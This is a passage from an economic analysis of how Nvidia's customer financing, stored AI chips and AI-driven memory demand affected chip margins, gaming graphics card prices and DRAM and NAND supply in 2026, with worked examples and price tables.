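The seller could sell all 60 units at 40 and take in 2,400, but it takes in more, 2,500, by selling 50 units at 50 and leaving ten unsold. Suppose it then finances customers who want the product but can't raise the money, so that buyers will take Q units at a price of 120 − Q. It can now sell all 60 units at 60, and its revenue rises to 3,600.

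| The seller's choice | Price | Units sold | Units unsold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything, no financing | 40 | 60 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Hold some back, no financing | 50 | 50 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Finance customers | 60 | 60 | 0 | 3,600 |

Unlike withholding, financing gets every unit to a customer, but buyers without financing pay 60 instead of 50 and buy 40 units instead of 50. A startup without an Nvidia deal could pay more because other startups have one, even though Nvidia is selling everything it has.

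Financing also works as a discount that only some customers receive. If the seller cut its price from 50 to 40 to sell the last ten units, it would lose 500 on the first 50 units and gain only 400 on the last ten. A loan or guarantee goes only to customers who wouldn't otherwise buy, and the invoice price for everyone else stays the same. If Nvidia later loses money on its investments in those customers, they in effect paid less than the invoice price, and its gross margin overstated the chips' profitability.

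Financing adds 1,100 in revenue, but the financed customers may default. At a price of 60, they take 20 units and owe 1,200. If they never pay, the seller still has 2,400 from everybody else, only 100 less than it would have earned without financing. Lending is cheap when the seller has already paid for the goods, so a company with a large number of wafers on the way might find it attractive.

Nvidia's guarantees could cost it far more than the chips, because some of them covered buildings. Suppose the seller also guarantees a lease worth 100 for each financed unit. It would lose 3,200 if its customers failed, and the financing would lose money on average if the chance of a complete default were above about 34%. The example also leaves out that neoclouds would probably fail together, in a slump in demand for AI that would reduce Nvidia's own sales too.

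Investors noticed this risk. *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026) reports that the cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt reached a record $82,000 a year, or 82 basis points, in July. That is still low. Under the usual assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money, it implies a default risk of between 1% and 2% a year. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter, so it can absorb many bad deals, though perhaps not one worth $250 billion.

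The amounts vary with what people count. The $750 billion in Stan's headline is the value of announced AI deals. Dina reports that Nvidia's filings list $36 billion of cloud backstops. Dina also cites the Journal's count of 129 venture deals in a year, a record, up from 49 in 2023. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, of which $390 billion are supply commitments. That leaves about $150 billion for customers, a little more than one quarter's revenue.

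The 2026 program probably doesn't explain much of Nvidia's high margin. The margin was already 73.4% in the quarter that ended in October 2025, well before the program. It was 75.0% in the quarter before the latest and 74.8% in the latest, when Nvidia paused some of its deals. So the margin barely moved when the financing grew or when Nvidia pulled back. Customers agree on orders and prices ahead of delivery, so some effect could still appear later. But most of the margin must come from something older, such as the long shortage, Nvidia's lead over its rivals or the financing it provided in earlier years.

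### Chips in warehouses

Futurism links the Journal's account to a claim by Ed Zitron, a writer and prominent critic of the AI industry. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, argues that Nvidia's revenue growth is almost entirely due to speculative purchases by cloud companies, which then take years to install the chips. Tangermann instead writes that Nvidia itself is keeping roughly half of its chip sales in warehouses. That can't be right as worded, because a chip that Nvidia has sold belongs to the customer, so Nvidia isn't withholding chips that a company like Amazon has bought and stored.

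Zitron's main evidence is about Microsoft. Working with the Guardian and a source who knew Microsoft's capacity, he found that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips. He puts these at roughly 2 gigawatts and $50 billion. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data-center capacity are centered on AI chips. Zitron thinks Microsoft's talk of adding gigawatts has misled people about how much AI computing it has. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory that "I can't plug in". In *What if we run out of capacity*, Tunguz lists this remark with similar complaints from other companies.

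*媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电*, a Chinese news article by 龙, describes internal Amazon documents obtained by Business Insider. According to the documents, Amazon is storing racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips in intermediate warehouses because their intended data centers have the space but not the electricity. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth in August and about $3 billion worth each month after that. An Amazon spokesperson said the company normally keeps hardware near a site until the power is ready, and called this best practice.

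Those deliveries come to about $11 billion from August through October, or roughly a tenth of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the quarter. That's a lot of idle equipment for one customer, and others may also be leaving equipment idle. Amazon will presumably plug in some of the racks within months.

But the "half" could be true without any unusual delay. Suppose sales double every year, as Nvidia's have, and each chip goes into service five months after it is sold. Then about half of the chips sold in the past twelve months are still waiting, because so many of the sales are recent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a lag of several months between sale and use when it estimates how many chips OpenAI has, though this is a modeling assumption and not a measurement. To support his claim, Zitron needs evidence that chips sit uninstalled for years, and slow construction at Microsoft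 is suggestive at best.

Nvidia's revenue can't settle the question. A sale counts as revenue even if the customer leaves the rack uninstalled, so doubled revenue is what Zitron would expect. The doubling is better evidence against the idea that Nvidia is hoarding finished chips, because unsold chips bring in no revenue. However, a company can double its sales while holding some stock back.

Rental prices are more useful because they show what people will pay for chips in use. According to 龙, renting a B200, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, cost $6.01 an hour in October on an index that Goldman Sachs was following. That was about 40% above January's low of $4.29 and close to March's record of $6.11. Even the old A100 still rented at good prices. The index covers immediate rentals outside the largest clouds, so it measures only part of the market, and Huang was urging some of the companies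 in that part to charge more. But neoclouds compete with each other and couldn't keep rents high for long if their machines were idle.

High rents for AI chips are consistent with the claim that chips are sitting in warehouses, because stored chips supply no computing and the resulting shortage pushes rents up. The rents are also strong evidence that the demand is real. Customers want more working AI chips than there are, and the immediate obstacle to running more, at least at Amazon, is electricity. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* draws the same conclusion.

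Stockpiling by customers can still raise the price of new chips. Amazon used to pay for equipment once it was installed. Now it takes ownership before a rack reaches the data center, apparently because it fears that competitors would get the hardware first. When several large companies do this, they compete now for chips they won't install until next year, and Nvidia can charge more without doing anything except sell to them. The effect would reverse if these companies came to expect chips to be easy to get, because they could stop ordering and use what they have.

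### Nvidia's replies

Critics call the financing circular because money that Nvidia invests in a customer can come back as an order for chips. Stan reports that Huang called this criticism "ridiculous" in July. Nvidia had already tried to answer it in an internal memo in November 2025, which leaked. Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* gives a hostile account of the memo. Huang and Kress rejected the comparison to Enron, an energy company that hid its debts illegally and collapsed in 2001.

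Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, responded to the events of November mostly by discussing sales. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that she raised the forecast for revenue growth in the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Nvidia also expects $130 billion in revenue for the current quarter, about 90% more than a year earlier. Companies' forecasts have been wrong before, but Kress would have had little reason to raise hers in November if she still expected the glut she had worried about in August.

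The financing also has an innocent explanation. A few cloud companies buy a large share of Nvidia's chips, and they are designing chips of their own. Any supplier in that position would want more customers, and lending to new ones is ordinary business, which carmakers also do. Many neoclouds, which compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are young companies that banks would turn away or charge high interest rates, so Nvidia's guarantee may be the reason they can enter the market.

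I think this explanation is probably true but doesn't fully clear Nvidia. A cloud company with its own chips can turn down a high price more easily than a neocloud that has built its business on Nvidia's chips. Moving sales from those cloud companies to neoclouds gives Nvidia a broader customer base, but also customers who are less sensitive to price. The deals could therefore lead to higher prices even if Huang didn't intend them to.

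### Rival chips

If Nvidia's margin came entirely from market power, the markup rule would imply that its customers don't have very good alternatives.

Nvidia's customers have a strong incentive to find alternatives to its chips. At a 75% margin, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. Suppose a cloud company designs a chip that also costs $10,000 to make but does half as much work. It needs two of them to replace one Nvidia chip, which saves it $20,000. Those savings have to cover designing the chip and rewriting the company's software, so this is worth doing only for a company that uses a great many chips. Google and Amazon do, and Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that their chips make up much of the world's AI computing capacity that isn't Nvidia's. Nvidia's share is over 60%.

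Smaller buyers can rent those chips through Google's and Amazon's cloud services or buy from AMD. Vincent (2026), in *DCF Poll*, notes that the server maker HPE is now shipping Helios, AMD's rack of AI chips. Helios matters for prices because it is a complete system that customers can buy, like Nvidia's.

The evidence on whether Nvidia is losing ground is mixed. In May its managers said it was gaining share in inference, the running of finished AI models, and that its sales should grow faster than the big cloud companies' capital spending, according to Kim's *An Interview with NVIDIA CFO Colette Kress*. Kim cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that this spending will grow 78% in 2026, and Nvidia's data-center revenue rose 110% in the latest quarter. Either Nvidia is getting a larger share of that spending or its sales to other customers, some of which it helped to finance, are growing even faster.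 By August, however, Huang was telling his staff that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, according to the Journal. If that account is right, it is the clearest sign so far that rival chips can limit Nvidia's prices, because the switch left Nvidia with wafers it didn't know what to do with.

Rivals' ability to compete with Nvidia depends on how much TSMC capacity and memory they can get. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's advance purchases keep rivals from getting enough production capacity. A customer willing to switch to a cheaper chip may find that its maker has also sold out.

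## Why gaming graphics cards became scarce and expensive

Nvidia's current GeForce gaming cards range from the RTX 5050, with a list price of $249, to the RTX 5090, at $1,999. Nvidia designs the GPUs, and partners such as Asus, Colorful and Galax build them into cards with memory and a cooler. Nvidia also sells some cards under its own name. GeForce cards depend more directly on Nvidia's supply decisions than any other consumer product does.

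### Shop prices in 2026

In late 2025 the cheaper cards sold at or just below list price, according to a survey by the hardware website TechSpot (2026). By April they cost about 5% more than list. The big jump came in August, when TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026) recorded an average rise of 15% in a month. The survey takes the cheapest model in stock in each of ten countries, so most buyers pay more than its figures. These are its US prices:

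| Card | Memory | List price | February | July | August | August price above list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $300 | $340 | $450 | 51% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $500 | $570 | $730 | 70% |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $550 | $600 | $800 | 46% |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,400 | $1,250 | $1,550 | 55% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $3,500 | $3,980 | $4,900 | 145% |
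| AMD RX 9070 | 16 GB | $549 | $570 | $620 | $630 | 15% |

Prices kept climbing in the autumn. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), published in early November, reports a 35% rise in three months. In August, the average card worldwide, excluding the RTX 5090, cost 28% more than its list price, so the premium was probably about 50% by the end of October.

Later that month, TechSpot wrote that GeForce prices often exceed 160% of list price, or 60% above list, which is true of some cards in some places. In August, only two of the eight GeForce cards had passed that mark in the US. The RTX 5050 passed it in October, at $420, but its price across the ten countries averaged 41% above list. In November, *Are Any Nvidia GPUs Really Affordable In 2026?* (Mears, 2026) found the RTX 5060 at $449.99, 51% above list, and called it the closest thing to an affordable Nvidia card.

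The RTX 5090 costs far more than any of these. In October, the cheapest one in stock at Best Buy cost $8,044.99, four times the list price, according to *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026).

### What is known about the cuts in supply

In December 2025 the hardware press, citing the Chinese forum Board Channels and the website Benchlife, reported that Nvidia planned to cut supply of the RTX 50 range by roughly 30% to 40% in the first half of 2026. About two months later, when Nvidia presented results for the quarter that ended in January 2026, Kress said she expected supply constraints to hold back gaming "in Q1 and beyond", as PC Gamer's *We expect supply constraints to be the headwind to gaming in Q1* reports. Gaming revenue for the quarter was $3.7 billion, up 47% from a year earlier but down 13% from the previous quarter. Nvidia attributed the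 drop to shops running down their stock after the holidays. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s QoQ Gaming Revenue Takes a Hit* also reports a warning that the next quarters would be "very tight".

In October, two people known for posting leaks on X claimed that Nvidia was about to phase out the RTX 5090. One of them wrote that its GPU, the GB202, would then go only into RTX Pro cards, which Nvidia sells to businesses for design and AI work. Shops did seem to be running out. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center* reported that the American chain had marked the card "Not Carried", and its *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* reported that the card was missing from Nvidia's own store and selling for $8,500 on Amazon.

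Jeff Fisher, who runs Nvidia's GeForce business, denied the rumor at an event in Taipei, saying the RTX 5090 had "certainly not been discontinued" and that supply was "somewhat constrained". The Taiwanese site 4Gamers reported his remarks, and Lilly (2026) quotes them in translation in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* Small shipments would empty the shelves just as a halt in production would, so the shortage is consistent with his account.

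Tom's Hardware also says that Nvidia "reportedly" put its RTX 50 Super cards, an expected update to the range, on hold. In November, TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* reported a similar rumor about the RTX 5080 Super. Neither report shows how many existing cards Nvidia is making.

Nvidia has confirmed that supply is tight, but it has published nothing that would show whether it made cuts of 30% to 40%. Its accounts used to give some idea, but by August it had stopped reporting gaming revenue separately, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money*. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, puts revenue outside data centers at about $8.2 billion for the quarter to October, but that includes chips for cars and robots as well as games.

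### What a chip and a gigabyte earn elsewhere

Nvidia had a strong reason to favor other products over gaming cards. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in the next fiscal year, but she expected growth of only about 70% because Nvidia couldn't get enough supply. When a company can sell everything it makes, using a chip or a gigabyte of memory in a gaming card means giving up what that part would have earned in another product.

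The GPU in the RTX 5090, for example, also goes into a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, which costs $13,250 according to Wccftech (2026).

| | RTX 5090 at list price | RTX 5090 at Best Buy, October | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one card, with one GB202 chip | $1,999 | $8,045 | $13,250 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 96 GB |
| Price per gigabyte | $62 | $251 | $138 |

Gaming and workstation cards can use the same GB202 chip, so a wafer yields the same number of chips for either. At $13,250 each, workstation cards bring in 6.6 times as much revenue per wafer as gaming cards at their list price of $1,999. They also bring in more per gigabyte of memory, because 96 gigabytes is enough for either one workstation card or three gaming cards worth $5,997 in total. The workstation card needs 64 gigabytes more than a gaming card, but that extra memory would have to cost $176 a gigabyte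 to cancel out the difference in price. Large buyers paid about $24 a gigabyte for ordinary memory in September.

At October's shop price of $8,045, however, three gaming cards would sell for about $24,000, so a company that was short of memory but had GB202 chips to spare would do better to make gaming cards. But Nvidia sells to its partners at a wholesale price, and if that price stays close to what the list price implies, Nvidia receives little of the $8,045. A list price that is too low can therefore make a shortage worse, because the card looks like a poor use of memory to the only company that could supply more.

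The workstation price may also be some months older than the Best Buy price, and both include the seller's margin.

For data-center GPUs, only a rough comparison is possible. On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt of data center at about $25 billion with Blackwell chips and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. She also described a 4.25-gigawatt site that would hold about 1.5 million GPUs. That is between $71,000 and $113,000 per GPU, or 35 to 57 times the list price of an RTX 5090, but it includes revenue from CPUs and networking equipment. Each of these GPUs also uses more silicon than a gaming chip, needs TSMC's scarce packaging, and comes with HBM, which takes more wafer per gigabyte. The revenue advantage per wafer is therefore much smaller than 35 times, though Nvidia doesn't publish enough to calculate how much smaller.

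Nvidia can put the GDDR memory used in gaming cards into workstation cards instead, and memory makers can use their wafers for HBM, the memory used in data-center chips like Vera Rubin. TechSpot says Nvidia directed the RTX 5090's memory to data-center GPUs, but that can't be literally true of chips that use HBM.

Nvidia may apply the same logic within its gaming range. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) says that Nvidia "purportedly" allocates memory by how much money it can make per gigabyte. At list price, the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti brings in $27 a gigabyte and the RTX 5080 $62. That RTX 5060 Ti was also the most overpriced card worldwide after the RTX 5090, as one would expect if Nvidia had cut its supply the most. The pattern is loose, though. The RTX 5070 Ti and the 8-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti both bring in $47 a gigabyte, but gamers wanted only the first, which sold for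 44% above list in August, compared with 14% for the second.

### Who keeps the difference

A list price is only a recommendation. In the earlier example with 30 units to sell, the maker recommended 50 but buyers would pay 70. The maker earns the same whether the shops charge 50, which lets the first buyers resell at a profit, or charge 70 and collect the extra 600 themselves.

Shop prices alone can't show who keeps the extra money. In August, the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti cost $301 more than its list price in the US. That money could have gone to the shop, the distributor, the card's manufacturer or Nvidia, which can raise its wholesale price without changing the list price.

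Some of the extra money does seem to be going to Nvidia. *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (Leong, 2026) attributes a round of price increases in November to Nvidia, of up to about $500 on some versions of the RTX 5090 and $370 to $420 on the RTX 5080. The figures come from a post on X that cites a Chinese trade source. Even if they are right, $500 is a small part of the $6,000 gap between the RTX 5090's list price and its October price at Best Buy. Unless Nvidia had already raised its wholesale price substantially, most of that $6,000 went to other companies.

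People who already own a card gain too, because they can sell it for more. Murtaza (2026), in *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay*, reports that second-hand RTX 5080 prices rose 27% in six weeks.

### A staged shortage or expensive memory

According to TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages*, Zitron instead argues that Nvidia is "channel stuffing", or pushing more AI chips onto customers than they can use in order to report higher sales. He cites Business Insider's report that Amazon was storing racks it couldn't yet plug in, and concludes that gamers went short because Nvidia was oversupplying its largest customers.

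Even if Zitron is right, the shortage of gaming cards is real, because Nvidia never made the missing cards. His theory tries to explain why Nvidia makes so many AI chips, and the high rental prices for those chips count against it. If the gaming shortage were staged, there would be unsold GeForce cards in a warehouse somewhere, and there is no evidence of any in Zitron's argument or the reports of empty shelves.

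The Wall Street Journal's report that Nvidia had committed to too many wafers is harder to reconcile with a real shortage, since a company with spare wafers and memory could have made more gaming cards. Kress told investors that same August that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Nvidia's internal forecasts would show which account was more accurate.

Memory prices explain the markups on mid-range cards well. In August, five of the eight GeForce cards sold for $15 to $21 above list price per gigabyte of memory. By September, the contract price of ordinary memory had risen by about $20 a gigabyte. The match is partly luck, because graphics cards use a different kind of memory and shops add their own margin. Before prices jumped, TechSpot estimated that if graphics memory tripled in price, Nvidia's 16-gigabyte cards would cost at least $250 more. Two of the three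 ended up about $300 above list.

Memory costs explain only part of the premium on the most expensive cards. The RTX 5080 sold for $34 above list price per gigabyte of memory, and the RTX 5090 for $91. At $20 a gigabyte, memory accounts for about $640 of the RTX 5090's $2,900 premium in August. TechSpot attributes the card's price largely to its 32 gigabytes of memory and its usefulness for AI, so gamers are competing with people who want it for work.

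The price increases between July and August also fit the memory explanation badly. Prices of most GeForce cards rose by around 20% however much memory the cards had, and some 8-gigabyte cards had the largest increases. Higher memory costs should have added more to the prices of cards with more memory. Shops may have been catching up after selling old stock cheaply, or a company in the supply chain may have used the shortage to raise every price at once.

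### The cryptocurrency precedent

A similar shortage occurred in 2017, when people bought large numbers of gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency by running calculations that earn digital coins. Miners wanted the same cards as gamers, so Nvidia had a strong incentive to make more of them. In 2026 most of the competition is for the memory and factory space needed to make the cards. The RTX 5090 is the exception, because AI users want the card itself.

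The AI shortage could also end differently from the mining shortage, because miners who quit could sell their cards to gamers, while a used data-center GPU is of little use in a gaming PC.

In November 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $290 million to settle a lawsuit over that period (Borja, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales*). Investors alleged that Nvidia had misled them about how much of its gaming revenue came from miners. Nvidia admitted no wrongdoing. The case was about what Nvidia told its shareholders, so the settlement is not evidence that it restricted supply or overcharged gamers. It does show how hard it is to tell from a revenue figure who is buying the cards, and Nvidia now publishes less about gaming than it did then.

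### What AMD and Intel did

Nvidia's high prices gave AMD and Intel a chance to win its customers, and for a while AMD took it. Prices of AMD's Radeon cards rose 11% between July and August, while those of Nvidia's GeForce cards rose 19%, and Nvidia's RTX 5070 Ti came to cost 50% more than AMD's RX 9070 XT. TechSpot attributes the difference to AMD's different margins and its use of GDDR6, an older and less affected type of graphics memory. AMD also released two new cards, though TechSpot had a very low opinion of one of them, the RX 9050.

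AMD's restraint didn't last. Leong reports that it raised prices before Nvidia did in the autumn, and by November TechSpot was reporting that Radeon prices were rising faster and catching up. TweakTown notes that AMD's gaming revenue had fallen 31% in a year, but AMD attributed the drop to weak console sales, so the figure is little evidence about its graphics cards. AMD also makes AI chips, so it faces the same choice as Nvidia about where to send its memory.

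Intel's Arc cards are cheap but hard to find. The Arc B580 cost $310 in the US in August, 25% above its list price. TechSpot often found only one or two listings for the smaller B570 in a whole country.

Intel's worsening supply suggests that Nvidia, AMD and Intel faced a shared limit, and all three need memory from the same few makers. If Nvidia alone had been holding back cards, AMD and Intel could have made more and sold them easily at these prices. AMD raised its prices instead, though it may simply have been glad to follow Nvidia's increases. Intel had few customers to lose and much to gain from selling more cards, yet its supply got worse.

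## How AI demand reduces the supply of ordinary memory and storage

Memory makers are producing more than ever. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a percentage in the low to mid 20s in 2026, according to moomoo's June transcript, *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. Ordinary memory is still scarce for other buyers because data centers take most of the increase, as both HBM and ordinary DRAM.

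### Three gigabytes for one

Memory makers use the term "trade ratio" for how much ordinary DRAM they give up to make a given amount of HBM. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the ratio at 3 to 1 against DDR5, the current type of DRAM for PCs and servers. By June 2026, a Micron executive put it at "more than three times", according to S&P Global (2026). Micron says the ratio rises with each new generation of HBM.

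HBM chips are larger than ordinary DRAM chips of the same capacity, because each one needs room for thousands of vertical wires to the chips above and below it. Makers also lose chips during stacking, because one bad joint can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 chips has a 97% chance of surviving, only 69% of stacks will work. If an HBM wafer held 45% as many bits as a DDR5 wafer, and stacking wasted a quarter of those, the ratio of usable bits per wafer would be about 3 to 1 in favor of DDR5. These percentages are illustrative, because makers keep the real ones secret. The newest generation, HBM4, has twice as many data connections per stack as its predecessor, HBM3E, which helps to explain why the ratio is rising.

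Moving one wafer to HBM removes one wafer of ordinary DRAM, but each additional gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. People sometimes count this ratio twice. Rojas (2026), for example, writes in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that each piece of capacity moved to AI memory removes about three times as much from the supply for PCs, phones and consoles.

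### Moving ten wafers

Suppose the memory makers process 100 wafers a month and turn 10 of them into HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields 3 units of memory, and a wafer of HBM yields 1. The makers then double their HBM wafers to 20.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers of HBM | 10 | 20 | +100% |
| Wafers of ordinary DRAM | 90 | 80 | −11% |
| Units of HBM | 10 | 20 | +100% |
| Units of ordinary DRAM | 270 | 240 | −11% |
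| All units | 280 | 260 | −7% |

The makers ship 7% less memory although every production line is full.

The effect on price depends on the elasticity of demand. This example assumes an elasticity of 0.3, a low value chosen because a phone or server is useless without memory. An 11% cut in supply, from 270 units to 240, then raises the price by 48%, since (270/240)^(1/0.3) = 1.48.

If demand also grows by 20%, so that buyers would want 324 units at the old price, the price reaches 2.7 times its old level. The two changes multiply each other, and the result is sensitive to the elasticity:

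| Price as a multiple of its old level | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM takes 10 more wafers | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Demand for ordinary DRAM grows 20% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Both | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Nobody knows the elasticity of demand, but it probably rises with the price because buyers look harder for savings. TrendForce reported in September that buyers were switching to smaller memory modules. Server makers, too, are economizing. Micron said in June that customers were putting somewhat less memory in each server than it had expected so that they could build more servers.

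The example also assumes that factories get a fixed number of bits from each wafer, but in practice that number rises every year. The 20% therefore represents growth in demand beyond what those improvements can supply.

A rising trade ratio reduces the supply of ordinary memory further. If the ratio went from 3 to 4 while HBM output doubled, HBM would need almost 27 wafers instead of 20. Ordinary output would fall by about 19%, and the price would nearly double even if demand didn't grow. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron also attributes a rise in its average cost per bit of DRAM to the higher ratio, though the effect on margins is small at current prices.

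### Servers that use the same memory as phones

A rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips has 72 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, and 36 CPUs with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary low-power DRAM each. At three times the wafer area per gigabyte, the HBM uses as much wafer as 62 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. The CPUs' memory adds 54 terabytes, so almost half of the rack's demand for memory wafers is for ordinary DRAM. The whole rack uses about as much wafer as the memory of 7,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

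Data center operators want low-power DRAM, the type used in phones, because it saves electricity. Micron says its low-power server modules use a third as much power as DDR modules.

The way people use AI has increased its need for ordinary memory. To answer questions, a model has to keep the text it is working on, called its context, in memory, and contexts now run to millions of tokens (pieces of words). A server may hold thousands of sessions at once. HBM is too scarce to store all the contexts, so the rest go into the DRAM beside the CPU. TechInsights (2026) writes that ordinary DDR memory has become a primary constraint on the design of servers that run AI models.

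AI agents carry out tasks by running programs and searching files. CPUs do much of that work, and each CPU needs its own DRAM, so agents add to the demand for memory. TechInsights reports that data centers are moving from about one CPU for every four GPUs towards one for every GPU.

Servers without AI chips compete for the same memory. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the big cloud companies, which were building general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, widened their orders from HBM and the largest server modules to server modules of many sizes. In the third quarter of 2026, the same companies signed long-term agreements and then ordered more server modules beyond those agreements. Evertiq gives this as the main reason contract prices rose.

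Micron estimates that data centers will receive more than twice as many bits of DRAM and NAND flash in 2026 as in 2024. Its other estimates imply that total memory shipments will grow by roughly 50% over those two years. If data centers take half of the world's output in 2026, the low end of CSIS's range, other buyers will get at most 20% more memory than in 2024. If data centers take 70%, other buyers will get at least 5% less. Phones also need more memory. Among flagship phones shipped in the third quarter of 2025, 59% had 12 gigabytes of DRAM, more than double the share a year earlier.

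Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke openly about the competition for memory on the podcast Cheeky Pint, where he called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers. After a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context, according to TechRadar.

### Older chips and consumer brands

The makers have also been withdrawing from older types of memory. DDR4, the generation before DDR5, still goes into many PCs, televisions, routers and industrial machines. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all made plans in 2025 to stop producing it. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, suggests that the boom surprised them because American tariff threats that spring had made a slowdown look likely. By November none of the three had stopped, and the shortage had made DDR4 more expensive than DDR5.

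An older type of chip can cost more than a newer one because the two aren't interchangeable. A machine designed for DDR4 can't use DDR5, so its maker has to bid for the remaining DDR4 or redesign the product. At the end of December, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) attributed DDR4's faster rise on the spot market to rapidly falling supply and to confirmed plans to end production. This is compatible with Hutcheson's point that production hadn't ended, since output can shrink for a long time before it stops.

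Smaller Taiwanese companies have filled part of the gap, but by taking wafers from their other products. According to TrendForce's *Specialty DRAM Price Nov. 2025* (2025), Taiwanese makers shifted capacity in late 2025 to increase profit, which tightened the supply of the even older DDR3. Consumer DRAM prices rose more than 20% in a month. Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, which mainly make older products, grew their revenue by 60%, 49% and 74% in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Their combined revenue was about $5.9 billion, or 3% of the world's DRAM revenue, so they can't replace much of what the big three give up.

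Micron has partly reversed course. By June 2026 it had started making a newer version of DDR4 at its factory in Manassas, Virginia, for the automotive, industrial, medical, aerospace and defense markets, but not for PCs.

In December 2025 Micron also announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand for memory modules and SSDs since the 1990s, saying it wanted to improve supply to larger customers in faster-growing markets. People upgrading home computers lost one of the best-known brands, but the closure didn't reduce wafer output, because Micron sells the chips to other customers. Most other module brands still buy from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. Borecraft's *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E* describes the consumer business as being wound down to feed AI memory. This overstates the change, because Micron's unit for phones and PCs had revenue of $11.5 billion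 in the spring quarter of 2026, 28% of the company's total.

In the summer quarter of 2026, Micron's phone and PC unit was the only one of its four units whose shipments fell, and it had the highest operating margin, 88%, up from 29% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. The unit that sells HBM and other memory to the big cloud companies had a margin of 76%.

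Memory makers sold less of their most profitable product partly because consumers were buying fewer devices, with phone and PC shipments down about 20%. But they had put servers first well before that. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025) reported that PC makers were getting flat or reduced allocations because suppliers favored server customers, and that some had turned to module makers for the rest. So the fall in shipments began with suppliers' allocation decisions, and high prices have since reduced demand as well.

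Some forecasts for these buyers are much worse. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. That can't refer to the makers' total output, because TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter and Micron forecasts revenue of about $61.5 billion for the same period, 13% more than in the quarter before. The figure is plausible if the sources mean the supply left for customers who haven't reserved any, which they may.

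Han also says that makers "continue to restrict shipments", and TrendForce's December bulletin mentions "strict output control". Either phrase could mean that makers are leaving production lines idle, or that they are rationing customers while running at full capacity. Micron's figures favor the second reading. Its inventory fell from 126 days' worth in November 2025 to 120 in May 2026, with DRAM below that average and "very tight", according to the company. Inventory would have risen if Micron had been holding back finished chips. Idle lines wouldn't show up in this figure, but Micron's DRAM shipments also rose in each of those quarters for which it reported them.

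### Storage

NAND flash was short for partly different reasons. HBM and NAND need different production lines, so making HBM doesn't directly use up NAND wafers. But both need cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and a company can replace the NAND machines in a hall with DRAM machines. Micron told investors in June that the industry was moving cleanroom space from NAND to DRAM and that this was holding back NAND supply. It expected its own NAND output to grow more slowly than the industry's roughly 20% in 2026.

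Memory makers also entered the boom running less capacity than they had built. Memory inventories stood at 31 weeks' worth in early 2023, according to Hutcheson, and makers responded by cutting production. NAND recovered more slowly than DRAM, and in late 2024 Micron announced that it would again cut NAND production, starting roughly 15% fewer wafers. Makers chose to make these cuts when prices were low, so the cuts are weak evidence about what makers did after demand returned in 2025.

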